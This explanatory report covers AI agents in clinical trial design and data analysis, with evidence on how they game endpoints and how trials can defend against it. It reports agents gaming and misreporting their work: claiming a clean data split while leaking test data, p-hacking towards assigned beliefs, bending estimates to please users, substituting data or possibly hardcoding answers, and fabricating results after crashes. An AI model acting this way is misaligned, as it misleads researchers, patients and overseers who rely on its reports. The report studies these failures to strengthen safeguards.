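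| Facts, details and the experts' decision tree | 71.5 | 54.7 |
| All of the above | 86.8 | 72.8 |

Models made more mistakes about timing than about all the other questions in the decision tree combined. If side effects take two months to appear and a new patient joins every week, the trial has to choose doses before the earlier results are in, which calls for a different design. The bottom row overstates the models' performance, because they followed the same tree that was used to produce the reference answers. Those answers also needed correcting. Experts rechecked 51 trials first labelled as testing drug combinations and moved 31 of them to the single-drug group.

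### Choosing who can join

Strict eligibility criteria slow recruitment, and sponsors often loosen them midway through a trial. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) cites estimates that 76 per cent of protocols are amended at least once and that 53 per cent change their eligibility criteria. It also compares successive versions of entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, and reports 85,083 changes to eligibility across 49,369 trials.

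They then gave models the old criteria and the amended protocol document, and asked for the new criteria. The best models averaged 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means "largely equivalent" to the real revision. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the two top performers, although its grades agreed fairly well with those of ten experts. The models were carrying out a change that people had already decided on, so the score doesn't measure whether the change was wise.

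*ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system of the same name, built on GPT-4o-mini, that proposes its own changes to trial protocols. It rewrites the eligibility criteria, doses and endpoints of failed trials, and a separate model predicts each new version's chance of success. The agent turned 34 of 60 failed protocols into predicted successes, at about 16 cents each.

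The same predictor that rewarded the edits also produced that result, and it is only modestly accurate. For trials that failed through poor enrolment, its ROC-AUC is 0.676, which means that it ranks one such failure and one success correctly about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An edit can therefore raise the score without helping a real trial, a risk that Xing and colleagues acknowledge.

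Companies already use related enrolment predictions. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the use of machine learning to pick the hospitals likely to recruit fastest. Those hospitals may treat different kinds of patients from the slower ones, so choosing for speed can also change the trial's patient population.

One of ClinicalReTrial's case studies shows how much a redesign can change the research question. The original trial tested liraglutide, a diabetes medicine, in people at an early stage of type 2 diabetes and planned to follow them for up to 260 weeks. In a later trial, the same company enrolled people already taking insulin and followed them for 26 weeks. Working from the original protocol, the agent proposed requiring three months on a stable insulin dose and setting shorter milestones. Xing and colleagues count these proposals as agreement with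 the company's experts.

Both trials measured the change in HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar, but they addressed different questions. One tested whether liraglutide works for years in people who have barely started treatment, and the other tested whether adding it to insulin helps over six months. The company's experts knew that they were starting a new trial. An agent that optimises predicted success gets its reward even if no one ever answers the original question.

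*Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes a method that uses Mayo Clinic health records to imitate a heart-failure trial, then rewrites the entry criteria to select patients like those who seem to benefit most. A trial with those criteria could be smaller, but its result would apply only to the kind of patients it enrolled.

### Simulated trials and digital twins

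A design team might also simulate a trial before paying for it. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested whether such simulators know anything about the treatment. Each simulator predicted the difference between two groups in a real trial, once with the treatment named and once with it hidden. The measure of skill is

interventional skill = 1 − (error with the treatment shown ÷ error with it hidden)

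where error is the mean squared error. A score of zero means that naming the treatment made no difference.

On 878 comparisons from 655 trials, a simulator trained on registry data removed 21 per cent of the error of a crude baseline when it was shown the treatment and 30 per cent when the treatment was hidden. Skill is one minus the ratio of the error remaining with the treatment shown to the error remaining with it hidden, so the simulator's skill was 1 − 0.789/0.703, or −0.12. It had learned how trials of a certain kind usually turn out, and seeing the name of the drug made its predictions worse. Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57 per cent of the error with the treatment shown and 46 per cent with it hidden, a skill of 0.20.

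That 0.20 could be too low, because the rest of a protocol often reveals the drug. A language model could identify the drug's class from the "hidden" version 45 per cent of the time. The figure could also be too high if the trial results were in the model's training data. Koyun checked an older open model, Llama 3.1, on 217 comparisons from trials completed after its training data ended. Its skill was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, which is too wide to settle the question. For now, a team choosing between two drugs should put little weight on a simulator's ranking of them, however accurate the simulator looks overall.

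In a clinical trial, a digital twin is a model's forecast of how a particular patient would fare. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) sorts the uses of digital twins by how much of the trial's data a model generates. In the safest use, every participant still joins a real treatment or placebo group, and the model adds one number per person, which is their predicted outcome on placebo based on measurements taken before treatment. Statisticians use this number to explain some of the variation between people. If its correlation with the real outcomes is ρ, the variance of the estimated treatment effect falls to roughly (1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the adjustment.

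Yang cites an analysis of an Alzheimer's trial in which this method cut the unexplained variance by about 9 to 15 per cent. A similar gain would reduce the size of each group in the pain trial from 98 people to between 84 and 90. If the model is poor, the trial gains little precision, but the comparison stays fair because people are still assigned to the medicine at random. The EMA accepted a version of the method in 2022. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports that the method's developer has piloted it in Alzheimer's and motor neurone disease trials.

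Replacing the placebo group altogether with a model's forecasts is much riskier. Everyone takes the medicine, and the estimated effect is the average of Y − f̂(X), the real outcome minus the model's forecast for someone with the same starting measurements on placebo. Suppose the model was trained on older trials in which placebo patients finished with a pain score of 4, but better physiotherapy means they would now finish at 3. A useless medicine leaves everyone at 3, and the formula gives 3 − 4 = −1, the one-point benefit the trial was designed to detect. The trial's data can't reveal the error, because nobody took the placebo.

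In simulations reported in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), forecast errors cancelled when they were the same for both groups. When the forecasts were off for only one group, the digital-twin method's 95 per cent confidence intervals missed the true effect in all 500 simulated experiments, even at the smallest error tested. Ordinary regression adjustment, which used the same forecasts as a covariate, stayed accurate. Companies have asked EMA about using digital twins as comparison groups, including for Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy. EMA is still planning its guidance on AI in clinical development.

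### Registers, versions and amendments

Most safeguards for the protocol predate AI agents. The sponsor enters the main features of the design in a public register before the first participant joins, and leading medical journals refuse to publish trials that weren't registered in time. The register keeps old versions of each entry, which let Ro and Abbasi-Asl count the changes. Registration lets outsiders see changes, including a switch of endpoint to get a better result, but doesn't prevent them.

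Each version of the protocol carries a date and a number so that every site can work from the current one. This matters more with agents, because an agent that retrieves an outdated version will follow it just as closely. One simple protection is to store a digital fingerprint of the approved file and program the software not to start unless the agent's copy matches.

To change an approved protocol, the sponsor writes a formal amendment that gives the new text and the reason for the change. The ethics committee must normally approve it before anyone acts on it, and the regulator must also approve the more substantial changes. The main exception is a change that removes an immediate danger to participants. Amendments are slow and expensive, so sponsors have a strong incentive to treat a change as merely operational. Ro and Abbasi-Asl cite a median cost of $535,000 per amendment in a late-stage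 trial.

SPIRIT 2025, the international standard for the contents of a trial protocol, lists 34 items, including the version, the schedule of visits and measurements, and the plan for telling people about amendments. An AI extension from 2020, written for the previous edition, adds items such as which version of the algorithm is used, how its input data are handled and how people use its output. The extension covers trials in which AI is part of the treatment or test under study, so it doesn't apply to an agent that drafts the protocol of the pain trial or runs its visits. Both standards also cover only what the protocol contains, and even a complete protocol doesn't prevent an agent from departing from it.

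### Setting the destination

In an interview with GEN, a biotechnology magazine, Le Cong of Stanford University argued that people in laboratories should frame the objectives, set the constraints, interpret the results and govern the risks, while AI handles execution. Drawing a comparison with self-driving cars, Cong proposed to "elevate humans to setting destinations" and let the machine drive.

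Machines repeat a procedure more exactly than people do, and many failures to reproduce an experiment result from a skipped step or a different temperature. But people hold knowledge that nobody has written down. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a system can follow its protocol, measure correctly and still ask the wrong question. Cong has a stake in the outcome as a co-founder of two ventures that build such systems.

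Some laboratories already let AI agents make decisions about experiments that people used to make. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which GPT-6 acted as principal investigator and Claude Fable 5 as experimentalist. People built the apparatus, described what it could do, and set limits on quantities such as voltage and power. Those limits protect the equipment, but they don't help determine whether a research question is worth asking.

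The larger difficulty is that deciding what an experiment is and carrying it out are harder to separate than choosing a destination and driving there. A car can take a different route and still reach the same address, but the way someone carries out a measurement is part of what the measurement means.

### A reminder that changes the endpoint

In pharmaphorum's *Agentic AI and the human element*, Ece Kalvaci, an engineer at a clinical trial company, gives the example of a protocol that requires daily reports from patients while the software sends weekly reminders. Suppose the same mismatch arises in the pain trial because the agent managing the reminders notices that people are ignoring them and switches from daily to weekly so that fewer people drop out. Participants now open the app once a week and give a single score for the whole week. For simplicity, assume they report their worst day.

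| | Pain in the last week | Average of daily scores | Weekly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Six days at 2, one at 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Medicine A, which dulls all pain slightly | Six days at 1, one at 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Medicine B, which prevents bad days | Seven days at 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the approved protocol, medicines A and B each lower the score by one point. With weekly reminders, A still lowers it by one point, but B lowers it by seven. The trial now measures protection from bad days instead of average pain.

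Randomisation doesn't fix this, because although the comparison is fair when both groups get the same reminders, it compares a different quantity. The sample size of 98 was calculated from the spread of the daily averages, so it no longer applies. If the switch comes halfway through the trial, the final data will mix two endpoints under one name, and the public register will still list the outcome as a pain score at 12 weeks.

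If the agent was right that daily reminders were failing, it should propose an amendment so that a statistician and the ethics committee can consider how the change would affect the endpoint. A workable rule is that an agent may change details such as the colour of a reminder on its own authority, but not who is included in the data, what treatment they get, how or when they are measured, or how the results are analysed.

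### Instructions and locks

Cong suggests adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." An agent that followed this literally would constantly ask for approval, because no protocol mentions every click. To ask only when necessary, it would have to notice that a reminder setting matters. *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), the paper by Cong and colleagues behind the interview, acknowledges that an agent can't reliably ask for help with a problem it doesn't recognise.

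In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, software developer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) gives a detailed account of written rules failing. An autonomous research program built from language models was learning to recognise songs by the band Goose from live recordings. Meiklejohn told it to keep training and test data separate, so that the test would measure how it handled performances it hadn't been trained on. The program paired the recordings and divided the pairs at random, so the same recording could appear in both training and test with different partners. The report showed a clean split, and no pair appeared in both sets, but many of the test recordings had also been used in training.

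Meiklejohn started again with a stricter written method, which reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its methods. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing blocked access. The method also ruled out treating the first and last 90 seconds of every track as the composed part of the song, but the code did that anyway. Meiklejohn abandoned both attempts and cleared the project folder, but 1,120 files derived from those attempts remained in shared storage, and a later run loaded 131 of them. Nobody could have known beforehand that removing those files would barely change the results, as it turned out.

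This is one person's account of a music project, so it can't show how often agents break such rules. It does show that a capable program can acknowledge a rule, report that it has complied and break it, with no sign of intent to deceive. Meiklejohn concludes that describing a safeguard in a natural-language instruction does not enforce it.

Ordinary software can enforce most of these rules. A check can reject any split that puts the same performance on both sides. The reserved recordings can sit in storage that the agent's account can't open until a person releases them and the system logs the release. Each file can carry a record of what produced it. The 90-second rule is harder to enforce. Software can search the code for the number 90, but a person has to review the choice of where a song's composed part ends, because that takes musical judgement.

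In the pain trial, the equivalent is an account that lets the agent read the approved schedule and draft amendments but not change the schedule. The software compares the reminder settings with the schedule and blocks the launch if they differ. Only the people responsible for the protocol can release a new version.

That comparison needs a schedule that software can read, and most protocols are long text documents. Agents can convert them, but unevenly. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, recovered 91 per cent of a protocol's activities, such as tests and questionnaires, but only 20 per cent of the encounters, the visits or contacts at which they take place. No model in that test recovered more than 41 per cent of the encounters. An agent could therefore record that the pain trial has a daily questionnaire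 but omit when people should fill it in. A person has to check the converted schedule against the approved document before the software enforces it, and again after every amendment.

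## How can an agent reach an endpoint without a real effect?

An agent can follow the approved schedule exactly and still report success for a medicine that does nothing. This can happen through specification gaming, which means meeting the stated measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. It doesn't require intent to deceive, because an agent that tries many analyses and keeps the most favourable one may be doing what its instructions reward. Unlike fabrication, it uses real observations.

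In the pain trial, it could happen in six ways:

- Surrogate: the trial measures a blood marker of inflammation, and the medicine lowers the marker but not the pain.
- Choice of endpoint: the agent compares pain, sleep, mobility and mood, then reports whichever improved.
- Stopping: the agent tests the results after every patient and ends the trial at the first good one.
- Dropped cases: the agent excludes people who did badly on the medicine, on the grounds that they missed some doses.
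- Leaked test data: the agent builds a model to predict who will benefit, and tunes it on the patients who were supposed to test it.
- Flawed score: the app records a missed report as zero pain, and the agent recommends a higher dose because it makes people too drowsy to reply.

### A better surrogate and more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers, and people with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped these drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. After an average of ten months, the risk of death from any cause was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95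 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm was 3.6 times as high.

The investigators stopped giving both drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report that recounts the history, notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, after there were more deaths and cardiac arrests on the drug than on placebo.

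The surrogate in CAST really improved, without any manipulation, and a trial that measured only extra beats would have counted as a success. An agent searching for the drug that best suppresses extra beats could easily recommend one of the drugs tested in CAST. Giving it more drugs to search through wouldn't help, because it would judge each of them by the same surrogate.

Laboratory agents can also reach an endpoint without a real effect. If an agent is scored on fluorescence as a proxy for the amount of protein, a reagent that glows by itself raises the score without producing any protein. A second measurement that works on a different principle, such as weighing the purified protein, would expose the error.

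### Choosing the endpoint afterwards

Switching endpoints was common long before agents. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each report with the protocol or register entry from before the trial began. The trials had specified 97 primary outcomes, and the reports presented 76 per cent of these as primary. Of the 818 secondary outcomes specified, only 55 per cent appeared at all. The reports also contained 365 new outcomes that the trial researchers hadn't declared as new, or about five per trial.

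Goldacre and colleagues wrote correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Some of the switches may have had good reasons, and the team deliberately didn't judge motives. But they cite an earlier review that included eight studies of the effect of switching, and it found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

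The danger of choosing afterwards is easy to calculate. Suppose the medicine does nothing and an agent tests 20 independent endpoints, each at the 5 per cent level. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The chance of at least one false success is then

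1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.049

In a real trial the endpoints are correlated, since people in less pain also tend to sleep better. This usually makes the risk without correction lower than 64 per cent, and the Bonferroni correction still keeps it below 5 per cent. But the stricter threshold of 0.0025 reduces the pain trial's chance of detecting a one-point benefit from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent. Restoring it would take about 187 people per group instead of 98. Sponsors therefore usually name one primary endpoint and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

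A similar correction works for early stopping. If the team requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five looks, the chance of a false success falls from the 14 per cent calculated earlier to 5 per cent. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the medicine does nothing.)

Dropping cases can be even more effective than extra tests. Suppose pain scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 and the medicine is useless. If an agent excludes the 10 people with the worst scores among the 98 on the medicine, the average there falls by about half a point. If it excludes 20, the average falls by about 0.9 points, almost the whole benefit the trial was designed to detect. Trials guard against this by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took their tablets. People who stop reporting their pain remain a problem,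 because someone has to decide how to fill in the missing scores.

### What agents do with an open-ended analysis

Researchers call it p-hacking when someone tries different analyses until one is statistically significant. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents do this.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents real data on four disputed questions. Two were whether coffee is good for people and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. The others were about social media and teenagers' mental health, and immigration and support for the welfare state. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received an opposing one. The researchers told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and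 never asked for a particular result.

Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the beliefs the agents had been assigned. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Part of the gap remained when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

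The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they saw more of them, and the final choice widened the gap. In one case, an agent from each camp found a similar, slightly negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief accepted it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Either decision is defensible on its own, which makes this kind of bias hard to catch.

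Miao and colleagues based their results on the 137 of 160 reported analyses in which an AI reviewer, working from summaries of the methods, found no major error. Three human experts reviewed each analysis in a sample of 40, and 31 received a pass from at least two of them. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass is modest evidence that an analysis was sound. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a person who disliked one answer could cheaply run another agent.

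Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration survey but got a different result. They tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy by running Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under every set of instructions.

| Instructions | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
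|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief that the hypothesis is true | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had no clear effect on either the estimates or the conclusions. The order to select favourable results changed most of Claude Code's conclusions but barely changed its estimates, so a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed the problem. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

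The change came mostly from missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Ten of the 20 conclusions cited such a rule. Under the order to select, only eight plans contained a rule and only two conclusions cited one. Twelve runs had no explicit criterion, and Claude Code declared support in at least ten of those.

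It isn't clear why beliefs mattered in one experiment but not in the other, since the experiments used different models and tasks. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single result from 100, so a preference could easily affect the choice. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates that an agent produced, so a biased choice among them would have little effect on the average. Picking a single result is more worrying in a clinical trial, because a trial usually succeeds or fails on one reported number.

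Both experiments used real data, where nobody knows the right answer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated prices at 50 hospitals and built in a price rise after some of them merged, so the correct answer was known. They asked 14 models to analyse the data, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with a stated aim, such as "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices post merger". They collected 2,160 responses, some of which analysed a version of the data relabelled as shop revenue. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording often shifted their estimates most when the user wanted no effect. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply.

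So a laboratory can't assume that a model with better benchmark scores will resist pressure better. The pattern doesn't always hold, though, since Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 hardly changed its conclusions when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to select favourable results.

Agents can also game a result by making an effect disappear. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They asked one to show that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to show no link. The first found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no link (p = 0.855).

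The two agents' results are compatible, although Fa and Culjak present them as conflicting conclusions. In the same units, the second agent's 95 per cent interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise and could not detect such a small effect. This was a demonstration with one pair of agents, but reaching a null result this way would be dangerous in a trial's safety analysis, where the sponsor hopes to find no difference between the groups.

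### When a language model takes the measurement

An agent might also read patients' free-text diaries and label each one "better" or "worse". The model then becomes part of the measurement, so whoever chooses the model and the prompt can influence the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that in at least 94 per cent of cases, some combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. With only the seven best models, some combination still produced a false effect in about 70 per cent of cases.

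Registering the analysis beforehand offers less protection here than usual. It normally works because the data don't exist yet, but a researcher who already has the diaries can try prompts on an existing model and then register the one that gives the desired answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register the prompt and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't tune the prompt to that model.

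They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, models read food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9 per cent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 per cent for the diaries. In a final preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared on the new model.

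The figure for the diaries is less impressive than it looks. The correct rate of choosing the second day was about 50 per cent, and a combination counted as a false effect if it chose that day at least 53 per cent of the time. With 100 pairs of days, a fair coin would reach 53 about 31 per cent of the time, so luck alone would make about 69 per cent of false effects vanish on the next attempt. Thomas and colleagues note that a result would need to reach 59 per cent to be statistically significant, and they also tried other thresholds. The reviews provide better evidence because every "AI-written" label there was an error. Even there, about a quarter of the false effects carried over.

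### Systems that run a whole study

The experiments so far gave agents a dataset and a question. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out an entire machine-learning study, from the idea to the finished paper. The task was to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that no model could have memorised the answers.

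Machine-learning researchers normally choose between versions of a model using validation data, which they keep separate from both the training data and the final test. If they choose by test score instead, the winner may simply be the luckiest version. Suppose 100 useless models each guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best will typically score about 54 per cent, which could be mistaken for a small real effect.

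To see which scores the systems relied on, Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five candidate studies. In the normal sets, the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the altered sets, they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both cases.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, normal (%) | Agent Laboratory, reversed (%) | AI Scientist v2, normal (%) | AI Scientist v2, reversed (%) |
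|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

Both systems were clearly choosing partly by test score. Thomas and colleagues cite this study, together with another, as evidence that such systems frequently p-hack without human direction. That claim is stronger than what Luo and colleagues found, because they altered the scores by hand to expose a preference and didn't measure how often a normal project ends with an inflated result.

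The same study looked for other routes and found both bias and carelessness. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47 per cent of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82 per cent of its selections. Neither system trained on the test data, and neither seemed to choose its measure of success to make the results look better.

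Both systems sometimes replaced the data. Luo and colleagues had corrupted some of the labels, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 70 or 80 per cent. In 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or generated its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the substitution.

An agent can also improve a score by storing the answers in its program. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 agents reduce an error score on recordings of Quran recitation. GPT-5.5's average error was 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude. But GPT-5.5's programs contained between 19 and 41 six-digit numbers that could be memorised answers, while Claude's contained none. Some of those numbers may be legitimate, such as the positions where chapters begin, and the comparison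 rests on only three runs per model. Even so, someone who saw only the error scores would have chosen GPT-5.5, although its results most needed checking.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI agent gaming the endpoint of a registered clinical trial. The evidence comes from machine-learning tasks, simulated data and new analyses of old surveys. The lack of a case is only mildly reassuring, because such gaming would be hard to see. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial just to compare the reported outcomes with the planned ones. If an agent kept the registered endpoint but tried 100 ways of analysing it, the comparison would not detect it.

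### Matching the defences to the routes

Clinical trials already have defences against most of these routes, and each has gaps.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked analysis plan | Choosing endpoints or dropping cases after seeing results | Choices that the plan doesn't mention |
| Blinding | Steering care, measurement or analysis towards one group | Side effects or stray files that reveal the groups |
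| Multiplicity control | False successes from many endpoints or repeated looks | Tests that nobody counted |
| Independent outcome assessment | Exploiting a score that the agent can influence | Errors that the assessor shares with the agent |
| Withheld test data | Tuning a model to its own test | Repeated use, and faults common to all the data |
| Replication with new data | Results that came from luck or selection | A surrogate that misleads every time |

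A locked plan has to be very detailed. Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the quantity to be estimated fixed in advance, and the agents' beliefs still produced similar gaps. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce a published study, and the agents reproduced its results when they had the original code. Without the code, they had to guess at details the written method left out, such as how to treat a number that meant "no answer" in the income data, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. A sponsor using an agent would therefore do well to lock the analysis code along with the plan, including the rule that turns the estimates into a verdict.

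In a blinded trial, neither the participants nor the staff who assess them know who received which treatment, so hopes about the medicine can't affect one group more than the other. Statisticians can also blind an agent that writes the analysis code. They give it a copy of the data with the treatment labels shuffled, then run the finished code once on the real labels. Tuning the code towards a favourable answer in the shuffled data doesn't help the agent get one in the real data. The protection fails if the agent can also read pharmacy records, or if a distinctive side effect reveals the treatment.

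Multiplicity control depends on an honest count of the tests. Software can log every analysis an agent runs, which is an advantage over human analysts, who rarely record the ones they discard. But analyses of the same data overlap so much that a Bonferroni correction for all of them would be too strict. Miao and colleagues suggest measuring how unusual the reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. For a reported result t₀, they define the m-value as

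m(t₀) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass review. If 2 per cent of the analyses give a result at least as low as the reported one, m is 0.04.

For the immigration question, this comparison used 4,392 agent analyses and cost about $100. Of the analyses reported by human teams, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected from random choice. Statistically significant results are naturally more extreme, but 40 per cent of the human teams' significant results had m-values this low, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents'. A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, but the result may still be correct. If most of the agents make the same mistaken adjustment, a correct analysis will look extreme.

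In clinical trials, an independent committee often decides whether a participant had, say, a heart attack, and its members don't know which treatment the person received. Some studies of agents use similar precautions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for example, used the agents' code to determine whether they had cheated, and the judges who assessed their reasoning and reports did not know which experimental condition had produced each answer.

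An assessor also needs to see more than the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find methodological flaws in studies by the two automated systems. Half of the studies contained the flaw it was asked to find. When the model saw only the finished paper, it was right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound studies. The researchers had planted some of the flaws, and subtler ones might be harder to find.

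Withheld test data protect a study only if the agent can't see the test scores while it is still choosing. In both of Luo and colleagues' systems, the component that picked the winning study could read those scores. Removing that access only requires changing permissions, but it wouldn't help with a faulty assay, because the withheld samples would have gone through the same assay.

In the weaker of its two senses, replication means rerunning the original analysis on the original data. Agents are becoming good at this. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, was 93.4 per cent accurate across 54 published papers, while Codex, running an older model than in the experiments above, was 62.1 per cent accurate. Rerunning the code catches mistakes and missing files but not p-hacking, because the same code and data will produce the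 same p-hacked result.

In the stronger sense, someone collects new data. Fa and Culjak argue that claims from an agent's analysis should count only as hypotheses until an experiment tests them, and that agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim could fail. New data would expose most results that came from luck, selective stopping or dropped cases. New data wouldn't have exposed the problem in CAST if researchers had again measured only extra heartbeats, because the drugs would have suppressed those beats in the new patients too.

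## How can anyone tell that an agent's data are real?

An agent that picks the most favorable of 100 analyses is still using real observations, whereas fabricated data don't come from any observation. In a finished report, both invented numbers and real numbers that someone has misread look just like correct ones.

Suppose the pain trial's report gives an average score of 2.0 for people on the medicine. That number could mislead in four ways:

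| Problem | How it might happen in the pain trial | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured | The agent writes 2.0 in the table, although no scores exist | The missing score file |
| Placeholder passed off as a measurement | The scores fail to download, so the agent's code generates 98 random ones to keep the program running | The code that produced the scores |
| Selective reporting | The app collects morning and evening scores, and the agent reports only the evening ones, which are lower | A full list of what the app collected |
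| Misreading | One hospital uses a scale on which 10 means no pain, and the agent averages its scores with the rest | The hospital's questionnaire |

Selective reporting includes p-hacking. The other three need different checks, because a search for invented numbers won't find a scale that someone read backwards.

### Invention without intent

A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, and after the words "mean pain score" in a results table, that is a number. If the model doesn't have the real number, it can supply a plausible one. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes AI agents in the Earth sciences, cites an answer that placed an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast, although the agent's data contained no such distance. The figure was roughly right, but nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers that came from data.

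Programmers often fill a table with random placeholder values to test their code before the real data arrive, and an agent may do the same when a download fails. If the table has sensible column names, a later step can mistake these values for measurements. In the Earth science project, agents filled variables with random numbers and gave them names that suggested the output of a scientific model. The project's software now scans the agents' code for this pattern and halts the run if it finds it. This check has already caught real cases. A tool that can't reach its data source must return a failure message identifying what is missing.

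Under US federal rules, made-up data count as research misconduct only if someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error is excluded. An inquiry would therefore look at the scientist who used the agent, and might consider whether publishing its numbers unchecked was reckless. If a doctor chooses a dose based on an invented average, the patient faces the same risk whatever anyone intended.

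### How often agents do this

The best-known figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 201 machine-learning research tasks taken from conference workshops. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten of the tasks, and in eight of them the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data. The logs showed that the agent often generated results to fill the gap after a program crashed or a software package was missing, even when it had been explicitly instructed not to fabricate them.

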